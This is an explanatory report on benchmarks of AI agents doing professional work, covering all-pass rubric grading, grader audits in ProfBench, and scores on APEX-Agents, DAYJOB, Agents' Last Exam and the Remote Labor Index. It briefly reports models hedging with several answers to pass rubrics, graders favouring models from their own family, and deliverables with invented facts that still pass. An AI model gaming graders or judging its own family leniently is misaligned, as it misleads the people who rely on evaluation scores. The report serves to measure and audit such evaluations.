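| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 57 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 56% |
| 98% | 32% |
| 95% | 5% |

Raising the pass rate on each criterion from 95% to 99% makes a complete pass about ten times as likely. All-pass scores can therefore stay near zero for a long time while models improve steadily, and then rise fast.

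Independence is unrealistic, because one mistake often causes several failures. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence will miss the facts, the severity, the exposure and the recommendation, while one that reads it carefully will probably get all four. When failures cluster like this, the same number of missed criteria falls on fewer memos, so more memos are perfect and the pass rate is higher than the formula predicts. Suppose all the criteria for an issue were met or missed together, and the agent handled each of the nine issues correctly 95% of the time. It would still meet 95% of the criteria on average, but it would pass the whole task 63% of the time instead of 5%.

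The latest scores fit this pattern. The table compares results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 held-out tasks, with the formula's prediction for a rubric of 57 criteria:

| Model | Criteria met | Prediction if independent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 12% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 8% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |

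Clustering is probably only part of the explanation. Rubrics in LAB range from about 20 to 100 criteria, according to *RRSI* (2026), and short ones are much easier to pass. If each criterion were independent of the others, an agent with a 96.3% pass rate per criterion would pass a 20-criterion task 47% of the time and a 100-criterion task 2% of the time. An even mix of tasks of these two lengths would give a pass rate of about 25%.

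Models can also rank differently on the two measures. Muse Ember meets slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max but completes more tasks, presumably because the criteria it misses are concentrated in fewer tasks.

Scores were much lower in May 2026. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported 7.1% for the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. Agents that checked and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average. The current scores come from corrected tasks and different software, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

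### Invented facts in work that passes

BigLaw Bench subtracts points for made-up information, but LAB's pass-or-fail criteria mostly list what the work must contain. A memo could meet all 57 criteria and still describe a contract clause that doesn't exist. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a version developed with Harvey, also checks each deliverable against the source documents and gives a task no credit if the work contains made-up information that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

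This changes the ranking. Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, the most among the top 15 models, but it averages 1.7 serious inventions per task and scores only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets 94.4%, averages 0.03 serious inventions and has the highest score, 20.8%. A firm that looked only at the share of criteria met would choose Muse Spark, which makes serious inventions more than 50 times as often as Astra.

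### Whether a nearly complete memo should count

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal. They call it "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or emerge after the deal closes. The partner who assigned the report also cannot tell from reading it that anything is missing. She would have to review the deal documents herself, which is the work she delegated.

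That argument is strong for hidden omissions but much weaker for flaws that anyone can see. LAB's criteria cover formatting as well as legal conclusions. A partner can fix a badly laid-out table in two minutes, but under all-pass grading that table lowers the score as much as a missed legal risk does. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) has a better basis for its all-pass rule, because the lawyers who wrote its rubrics judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer. It also reports partial credit as a secondary score.

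Some of the best evidence for partial credit comes from Harvey. While building the research extension, Toulme's team found that many partly correct answers still help a lawyer. For example, an analysis that is slightly off but cites the main cases is a useful starting point. Answers generally became unhelpful only when they met less than 60% of the criteria. Harvey also uses partial credit when it trains its own models on tasks like LAB's, rewarding them for the fraction of criteria they meet. This makes sense because an agent that almost never completes a task would learn very little from an all-or-nothing reward.

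The right measure depends on how closely the work will be checked. The share of criteria met better indicates how much a model will help a lawyer who reviews and finishes every draft, while the all-pass rate is more useful to a firm that wants to send the memo out after a quick look. Artificial Analysis also publishes a near-pass rate, which counts work that misses no more than one or two criteria. This helps separate models that nearly finish from those that fail badly, though a near-pass may still miss the criterion that matters most.

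All-pass grading also makes the score very sensitive to mistakes in the rubric. If a criterion in APEX's copyright task had the wrong deadline, a correct memo would lose one point out of 22, but under all-pass grading it would fail the whole task. Harvey recently removed 17 impossible criteria from the 120 held-out tasks. If each was in a different task, even a perfect agent could not have scored above 86%.

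Grading errors do similar damage. Vals AI found that the automated graders could not read tracked changes in Word files, so they could not grade criteria about contract edits until Vals AI fixed the software. Even a grader that wrongly failed only 1% of the criteria a memo had met would reject 44% of perfect memos graded on 57 criteria, if its errors were independent.

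## Checking the automated grader: ProfBench

A doctor who spent one minute on each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need about 20 weeks of full-time work to mark one model's answers. Most professional benchmarks use an automated grader to avoid this. Their scores therefore depend on both the model that wrote the answers and the model that marked them.

The basic way to check an automated grader is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers and compare the verdicts. NVIDIA's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is built around more than 7,000 expert verdicts on whether a report meets a criterion. Its tasks are used to test models that write reports, and the verdicts to test models that grade them.

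### Who wrote and marked the tasks

ProfBench has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each is a request that an expert might give a junior colleague, and it takes a report of several pages to answer. In one finance task, an investment bank is considering a unit for health and social projects. It wants a memo on how the International Finance Facility for Immunisation raised money for vaccines on capital markets, and whether other causes could do the same. One criterion requires the memo to state that breaching the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Another requires it to include that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments, which a good banker might well leave out.

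The 38 experts came from eight countries and had worked for an average of about five years since their last degree. About 45% held a PhD and 18% an MBA. For each task, one expert wrote the request and the criteria, then marked reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and a reviewer checked each stage. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and the experts were not allowed to use language models. With about 31 criteria and three reports per task, they gave 7,347 verdicts in total.

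Two more experts from the same field marked 1,127 of these cases again. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. The criteria probably explain much of the difference, since it is easier to judge whether a memo mentions a liquidity policy than whether a reply properly sought missing information.

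Some of the physics and chemistry tasks resemble long exam questions. In one, the model must derive a matrix that describes how an atom's quantum states change around a closed loop. The reviewer praised the problem as "well-posed and non open-ended". Some of the chemistry tasks are closer to laboratory work, such as planning the synthesis of a compound. A bank or consultancy would learn more from the finance and consulting scores than from the total, which includes physics and chemistry.

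### Measuring accuracy and bias

The grader receives a report and one criterion, without the original request, and answers yes or no. Wang and colleagues compare its answers with the experts' using macro-F1, a measure that gives equal importance to recognising criteria that a report meets and criteria that it misses:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)]

where:

- a is the number of criteria that both the expert and the grader mark as met
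- b is the number that the grader wrongly passes
- c is the number that the grader wrongly fails
- d is the number that both mark as not met

Simple agreement with an expert can make a useless grader look good. Suppose a model meets 96 of 100 criteria, as the best ones do on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. A grader that marks every criterion as met without reading the work agrees with the expert 96% of the time. Its macro-F1 is only 0.49, because it never identifies a failure.

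The second measure, the Bias Index, shows whether a grader treats models unequally. For each of the three report writers, Wang and colleagues subtract the share of criteria that the experts passed from the share that the grader passed. The index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. A grader's overall score is its macro-F1 minus its Bias Index, both on a scale of 100:

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Bias for o3 | Bias for R1 | Bias for Grok 4 | Bias Index | Overall |
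|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed effort | 78.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 77.0 | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 54.1 |

GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses, scores all three models about five points too high. This hardly affects the ranking, so its Bias Index is low, but the scores overstate the share of work done well. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning grades o3, another OpenAI model, much more leniently than the other two. GPT-4.1 nano scores o3 far too low, so a high index does not always mean that a grader favours models from its own developer.

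Small differences in the Bias Index mean little. The graders were tested on the public half of the data, which has about 1,160 verdicts per report writer. An unbiased grader that got one verdict in five wrong would typically have an index of about 2 by chance, if its errors were independent. The index can therefore identify GPT-4.1 nano as biased, but it can't show that a grader that scores 0.5 is fairer than one that scores 2.

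### A cheap grader and its mistakes

Wang and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as the grader. More reasoning made it more accurate on physics, chemistry and style criteria, but also increased its bias towards o3. They therefore used high reasoning effort for those criteria and low effort for the rest. This mixture matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score and cost $0.70 for all the public verdicts, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. However, they chose the mixture using the same verdicts they scored it on, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

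ProfBench also describes a cheaper way to test models that write reports. Scores vary much more between attempts on some tasks than on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored anywhere from 11 to 64 on one chemistry task, but always between 82 and 96 on another. Generating more reports for tasks with variable scores and fewer for those with stable scores reduced the average from 16 reports per task to four.

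NVlabs' *ProfBench*, the project's code page, gives the cost of one run with o3 as $12, compared with about $300 for HealthBench and $8,000 for PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research. The page's claim that this saves two to three orders of magnitude is true for PaperBench but not for HealthBench, which costs only 25 times as much. HealthBench costs more because it has more items. Its 5,000 conversations cost about 6 cents each, while ProfBench's roughly 160 reports cost about 7.5 cents each.

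The chosen grader disagrees with the experts on roughly one verdict in five. The experts' kappa implies that they disagree with one another on only about one in twenty. Even so, the grader's final scores are close to theirs, because its wrong passes and wrong fails mostly cancel out:

| Report writer | Score from experts | Score from grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.7 | 53.5 |
| Grok 4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
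| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.1 | 46.8 |

The order is the same, but o3's lead over Grok 4 grows from 0.9 points to 3.0. The change may be due to chance, but it shows how errors of about one point can distort a close comparison. Under all-pass grading, the errors would not cancel out, because one criterion wrongly marked as failed is enough to reject a perfect report.

Wang and colleagues read some of the grader's reasoning to see where it went wrong. One criterion required a reaction to take place in diethyl ether. The report named ether as the main solvent at the start and described the reaction later, but the grader failed to connect the two passages. In another case, the grader gave credit for a definition that the report had used in a calculation but never stated.

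A third supposed grader error looks more like a fault in the rubric. The criterion describes the formation of an ylide, a reactive intermediate, as a substitution reaction. According to the grader's explanation, substitution instead produces the salt from which the ylide is made, and a base then removes a proton to form the ylide. The grader was right by the standard textbook account. Some of the errors counted against the grader may therefore be the experts' mistakes.

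Criteria written by experts still seem much better than those written by models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric grading, reports that graders' accuracy on a test called RubricBench rose by about 27% when expert criteria replaced model-written ones.

### GPT-5's score and the leaderboard since

GPT-5 scored highest among report writers in 2025, with 65.9%, followed by o3 with 61.4%. The score is the share of criteria met, with each criterion weighted from 1 to 4 by importance. GPT-5 scored 80.0% in consulting, 70.6% in chemistry, 63.7% in finance and 49.3% in physics.

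The models received documents that the experts had already found and cut to at most 20 pages per file. Some of the originals ran to hundreds of pages. When Wang and colleagues withheld the documents, o3's score fell to 52.0%, and adding web search raised it only to 56.1%. Part of the 65.9% therefore depends on research the expert did in advance.

GPT-5 still leads the table for models that receive documents with the prompt on NVIDIA's *ProfBench* leaderboard page, with 65.9%. But NVIDIA last ran that version in September 2025, and the table includes none of the stronger models released since, so the top score is out of date. In June 2026, NVIDIA updated a separate table for models that receive only the prompt.

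NVIDIA also published scores for seven downloadable models with web search, on the information page for a model it released that month. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest, at 59.9%, and NVIDIA's own model scored 56.0%. These scores can't show whether the models have caught up with GPT-5, because GPT-5 had the experts' documents.

### When a grader marks its own family

ProfBench's grader and its top report writer both come from OpenAI, which raises the question of self-preference, the tendency of a grader to favour its own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models as graders of one another's work. They began with tasks that a computer can check, such as writing without commas or producing code that passes a test. For each grader, they calculated

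self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A grader that wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. On the programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It was right on 97% of all verdicts, so wrong passes were rare, but they were concentrated in its own work. This could be because better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

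HealthBench has no computer-checkable answers, so each grader was compared with a majority vote of five models from different companies. With each grader's general strictness accounted for, GPT-5 gave itself more than 4 extra points out of 100, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that carry penalties and for those on communication or emergency referrals. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed often about emergency referrals, which makes a biased verdict harder to recognise there.

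The results are fairly reassuring for ProfBench. Its grader, gpt-oss-120b, had a ratio of 6 on programming but 1.0 on HealthBench, where it was about 2 points harsher on GPT-5 than on the average model. HealthBench tests medical chat, which is closer than programming to the report writing in ProfBench, though it is still a different task.

Grader bias is more worrying in HealthBench Professional, which uses GPT-5.4 as its grader. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 there by 1.8 points, and a bias as large as GPT-5's preference for itself would more than explain that lead. However, a grader may favour a later model from the same company less than it favours itself.

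A panel of graders from different companies helps reduce self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five graders was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, but some self-preference remained. The accuracy of the members mattered more than their variety. In 2025, Mercor replaced APEX's three-company panel with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mercor doesn't name the current grader, so readers can't tell whether family preference contributes to the Gemini models' lead on APEX-1.

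Self-preference was also much stronger when a model chose between two answers than when it marked single criteria. This is a reason to be cautious about GDPval-AA, where language models compare deliverables in pairs.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how models grade university-level mathematical proofs, found that favouritism within a model family was small compared with graders' general tendency to mark too generously.

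### Why agreement figures cannot be compared

OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval to choose between deliverables as an expert would. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Guessing between two deliverables would produce agreement about half the time if there were no ties, so the grader exceeds chance by about three quarters as much as the experts do.

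*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, applied the same agreement measure to single criteria and found 96.2% agreement between its grader and humans. This does not necessarily make its grader better than OpenAI's, because choosing the better of two marketing plans involves weighing many merits, while a criterion may only require checking whether the plan includes a budget. The human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the grader disagreed with people about 19 times as often as they disagreed among themselves.

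*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared an automated grader's overall scores for answers to business cases with human scores. The grader's score was within ten percentage points of a human's 40% of the time, while two humans' scores were that close to each other 46.7% of the time. The grader's scores were also 6.4 points higher on average than the humans'.

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
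|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better | 66% agreement | 71% agreement |
| *MKA* | Whether the work meets one criterion | 96.2% agreement | 99.8% agreement |
| ProfBench | Whether a report meets one criterion | Macro-F1 of 0.79 | Kappa of 0.91 |
| Business cases | How many points an answer earns | 40% within ten points | 46.7% within ten points |

HealthBench also compares its grader with physicians by macro-F1 on single criteria. All five models in Pombal and colleagues' panel scored above 0.6 on this measure. These scores are lower than ProfBench's 0.79, but no grader can agree consistently with physicians who disagree among themselves. APEX's original panel also voted on single criteria, so its agreement with experts can't be compared with GDPval's 66% either.

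When experts disagree, their average score is a better standard than any one expert's score. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three people graded the same answers and all agreed in only 3 of 20 cases. The automated grader's scores still followed the humans' average closely, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports using the grader to compare models, but not to decide whether a particular piece of tax advice is sound.

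### How to audit a grader

A buyer or benchmark maker can check a grader with a few hundred answers and some expert time. The answers should come from strong and weak models from several companies, especially the models whose scores matter for the decision.

1. Have at least two experts mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it or what the grader decided. Calculate how often they agree with each other before looking at the grader. If they often disagree, rewrite the criteria first.
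2. Count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. For medical or legal work, a wrong pass is usually the more expensive mistake.
3. Subtract the experts' score from the grader's for each model. If the difference is largest for the grader's own family, grade the answers again with a model from another company and see whether the ranking changes.
4. Add repetition and irrelevant background to some answers without adding anything useful. If the scores rise, the grader is rewarding length.
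5. Put a known error deep inside a file, such as on the third sheet of a workbook, and replace another file with a blank one. A grader that passes either has probably not opened the file or not read all of it.
6. Run the grader several times on the same answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy and bias on ProfBench varied by no more than 0.2 points across three runs, but a stable grader can still repeat the same mistake each time.

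Checking whether the grader favors long answers requires a controlled test, because longer answers may deserve more points. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write more briefly, its reports became 31% shorter and its ProfBench score fell by 3 points, but the missing text may have contained facts that the criteria required. A controlled test can pad an answer without adding such facts, so a higher score for the padded version would be a grading error.

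A grader can also be too harsh when it cannot read or run a file properly. Vals AI's graders could not read tracked changes in contracts, and the grader in *MKA* sometimes marked interactive work as failing because it read the code without running it. An expert who opened the same file would have seen that it worked. Auditors should inspect what the grader receives, especially if the benchmark converts spreadsheets or slides to plain text before grading.

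The audit no longer applies once the grader or the models change. ProfBench's bias figures come from three 2025 models, so we can't tell from them how its grader would score the much stronger reports that models write now.

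## Testing whole assignments with files and software

In APEX, ProfBench and GDPval, an expert picks the documents before the model starts, but at a bank or a law firm, finding them is part of the job. An analyst may get a two-line email and a shared drive with hundreds of files, many left over from other deals. Several newer benchmarks recreate this situation for agents, and the best scores on them range from about 11% to 84%. Much of that variation comes from how the makers chose and graded the tasks.

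### A simulated workplace, step by step

Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, set out to test whether agents can deliver work that is ready for a client. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces, which the company calls worlds. The tasks are divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, describe how it works:

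1. A team of professionals acts out a project for five to ten days. One plays the client, and the others take roles such as partner or analyst. In one world, consultants at an invented firm plan a wellness company's expansion abroad. Their emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides become the simulated workplace, which holds 166 files on average.
2. Experts write about 15 tasks for each world. Each task is a single message, and the agent can't ask questions about it. One message requests a company's price-earnings ratio, based on the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The agent has to find both files.
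3. A program called a harness connects the model to the files and to nine applications, including mail, calendar, chat and spreadsheets. It tells the model which tools exist, carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. When the history gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary.
4. The model works in a loop, choosing an action and reading the result, until it submits an answer. An attempt fails if it goes beyond 250 steps, by which point the agent is usually repeating itself. Web search is off, so that later runs take place under the same conditions.
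5. An automated grader checks the answer, and any files the agent changed, against a rubric. The attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

Most of the deliverables are small, despite the elaborate setting. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to write a message, and the average rubric has four criteria. The benchmark therefore tests finding information and calculating more than producing a finished report. A single number can still depend on many earlier steps, especially in banking.

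To check the tasks, experts who had not seen them before did 96 of them from scratch. They found minor faults in 10% of these tasks. They took 1.37 hours per task on average, and the estimate for the same tasks was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. The paper reports a 33% overestimate because it compares the experts' average time on the sample with the estimate for the whole benchmark.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the worlds deliberately include duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. They can't say how realistic this clutter is, but GDPval has nothing like it.

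### How APEX-Agents scores rose from 24% to 84%

At launch in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, passing 24.0% of tasks. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, which means many failed attempts contained something useful. Agents were also inconsistent. In eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but no model solved more than 13.4% all eight times.

By the summer, models had learned to hedge by offering several answers, and some tasks encouraged this by leaving a choice open. Three expert audits cut the APEX-Agents benchmark to 80 tasks per job, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). The new version has 240 tasks in 31 worlds, with an average of 3.98 criteria per task, according to Mercor's dataset page, *APEX-Agents 1.1*.

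Bennett and colleagues put the missing instructions in the world's files, such as an email, rather than in the request. Each task now has one right answer, but the agent may have to look up the firm's preferences to reach it. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and chats in 93% of its attempts. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched them in only about 15%, though they performed noticeably better when they did.

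The February score below comes from Brand and Burnham. The last three come from Mercor's leaderboard, its *APEX newsletter* and its home page, *Frontier data for frontier AI*.

| Date (2026) | Version | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0 | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| Early September | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| Late September | 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
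| October | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |
| November | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The jump in scores between February and September overstates the models' progress because, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, clearer tasks raised scores overall. The gain of nearly 16 points since September was measured on a single version of the benchmark. Carbon's lead over Argon is well within the margin of error, which is more than four points for each model.

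Training on similar work may explain some of the rise. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on APEX-Agents. Mercor sells such tasks to AI developers, and a model trained on them may improve more on this benchmark than on office work in general.

Two kinds of score are also easy to confuse. The final leaderboard for the first version, on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% in law. This figure is the average share of criteria met, so it isn't comparable with the 24.0% reported at launch, which is the share of tasks passed.

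Grader errors probably account for some of the remaining failures. In tests on hand-labelled criteria, the version 1.1 grader wrongly failed 8.0% of the criteria that answers had met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer to a four-criterion task would pass only 72% of the time. The leading models score higher than that, so the errors must be rarer on ordinary answers or concentrated in a few tasks.

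### Short requests and hidden problems in DAYJOB

Surge AI released DAYJOB's 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks in September 2026 and added 50 tax tasks in October. The requests resemble quick messages from a colleague. One asks only for a short write-up of a case for the next "M&M", a hospital meeting about cases that went badly. Healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, compared with 337 words and one file in GDPval's open subset. The agent must work out its own role from the files. The task creators estimate that a task would take a professional 14 to 17 hours on average.

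Some requests are based on a mistake that the agent has to notice. In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client its first fund reports and asks whether there is any reason not to. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a position worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended holding the reports, but only because of two smaller pricing errors with a net effect of $132,000. It missed the cents-for-rand error, which was nearly 200 times as large, and wrote that it had found no other reason to wait.

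In the tax set, a woman called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing its sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Sellers who have lived in a home for two of the previous five years can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax, and GPT-6 Astra correctly found that both dates would satisfy this rule. Surge AI reports that in five attempts the model never warned her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the warning all five times.

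A good adviser would add the missing sentence, because sales sometimes fall through and the tax on $250,000 would be $37,500 at a 15% federal rate. Astra answered the question, however, and the omission would cost Anna nothing if the sale closed on time. One case can't establish which model is the better adviser, and Opus 5.5 passed only 9.2% of attempts on the whole tax set.

DAYJOB's healthcare and finance parts use all-pass grading, in which a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The median number of criteria per task is 47.5 in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Opus 5.5 has the highest score in both, with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, while the median scores of the 30 model configurations tested are 0.6% and 2.5%. The best score on the tax part is lower than either of Opus 5.5's scores, even though that part uses a looser 95% rule.

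Claude Opus 4.8 grades the healthcare and finance assignments, and it may favour other Claude models. Even slight leniency on each criterion could add up to a large advantage when an attempt has to meet about 50 of them.

### Agents' Last Exam and real freelance projects

Researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, released *Agents' Last Exam* in June 2026. Its 1,490 tasks span 55 fields and started as projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and in most cases a script grades the resulting files. For a file that guides a cutting machine, the script gives zero if the tool would collide with anything. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished surface would match the reference.

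Scripts are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they limit which work the benchmark can include. The organisers accept tasks such as rebuilding an existing game but reject tasks such as designing an original one, because no script can grade the design.

At launch, the best result was 24.0%, from GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. About three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the work or choosing a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where an expert would have used specialised software.

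Gemini 4 Carbon now leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard based on 122 public tasks, with 45.9%. An earlier *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard had 147 tasks, and part of the rise in scores since then comes from changes to the test. In the same harnesses, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38.2% on the earlier leaderboard to 43.4% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra went from 34.2% to 42.6%.

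The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had bought. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, who needed 28.9 hours on average and charged about $630. The projects include 3D models, animations, architectural drawings and music. Human judges compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The organisers keep 230 of the projects private.

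When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The latest result, from July 2026, is 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% at the time. Models released since then could well score higher.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which co-created the benchmark, describes changes to the setup as well as the models. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it. The increase from 2.5% therefore reflects both better models and a better setup.

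The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The agent estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while the human judges had put it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the mismatch, and today's agents are weak at using such software.

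### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | Average professional time | What counts as success | Best at launch | Latest best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 1.8 hours (version 1.0) | All of about 4 criteria | 24.0% | 84.2% |
| DAYJOB healthcare | 13.6 hours | All of about 48 criteria | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| DAYJOB finance | 16.6 hours | All of about 58 criteria | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| DAYJOB tax | Not stated | 95% of criteria | 10.8% | 10.8% |
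| Agents' Last Exam | Often days or weeks | Full marks, mostly from a script | 24.0% | 45.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | Human judges would accept it | 2.5% | 15.8% |

The effect of strict grading is the easiest to measure, because the same work can be scored by different rules. If DAYJOB required attempts to meet only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 would pass 62.4% of healthcare attempts instead of 24.7%, and 58.3% in finance. Longer rubrics also lower pass rates. An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 89% of tasks with four independent criteria, but only 18% with 57. That difference is larger than the gap between the top scores on APEX-Agents and DAYJOB finance. This doesn't prove that the agents do equally good work on both, because a criterion in one benchmark may be much harder than one in the other.

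Looser rules, however, can let flawed work pass. In the fund-report task, a model could find the $25.7 million error, give the wrong condition for releasing the reports and still pass at 95%.

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index probably have more to do with the kind of work than with its length. A long assignment gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but success on the index doesn't fall for projects that take people more hours. Current models can finish some digital artwork in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Brand and Burnham note that the projects needed output that judges could inspect by eye or ear, which favoured multimedia, a weak area for language models.

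Agents score lower on vague requests when they don't look for the missing information. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's shortened prompts, and the agents that rarely opened the mail in APEX-Agents 1.1 lost points for the same reason. DAYJOB is harder in this respect because the agent has to discover both the problem and how the firm likes to solve it.

Makers also select tasks that models fail, as with GDPx. Experts writing tasks for APEX-Agents could test them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make them harder. Those three models scored between 18.3% and 18.4% at launch, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used this way, scored 23.0% and 24.0%. This gap would be expected if the tasks targeted weaknesses specific to the first three models, though the other two may simply be better agents. Scores on such tasks can also rise quickly, because a new model may not share those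 weaknesses.

### Changing the software around the model

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored between 19.1% and 24.0% in five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 13.2% and 20.4% in three. The choice of model still mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness.

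Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The tasks are personal rather than professional, but the agents face similarly cluttered folders. Three of the models show how much the pairing can matter:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
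| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

Average scores barely differ between the harnesses. But GPT-6.1 Sol leads Fable 5.2 by three points in OpenClaw and trails it by almost ten in Claude Code, so a buyer who tested both models in only one harness could choose the wrong model for the other.

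Some of these differences come from small, recurring mistakes that fail the whole attempt under strict grading. The restaurant task required the agent to name the files it used to make its choice. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the required sources. GPT-6.1 Sol made that mistake in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw.

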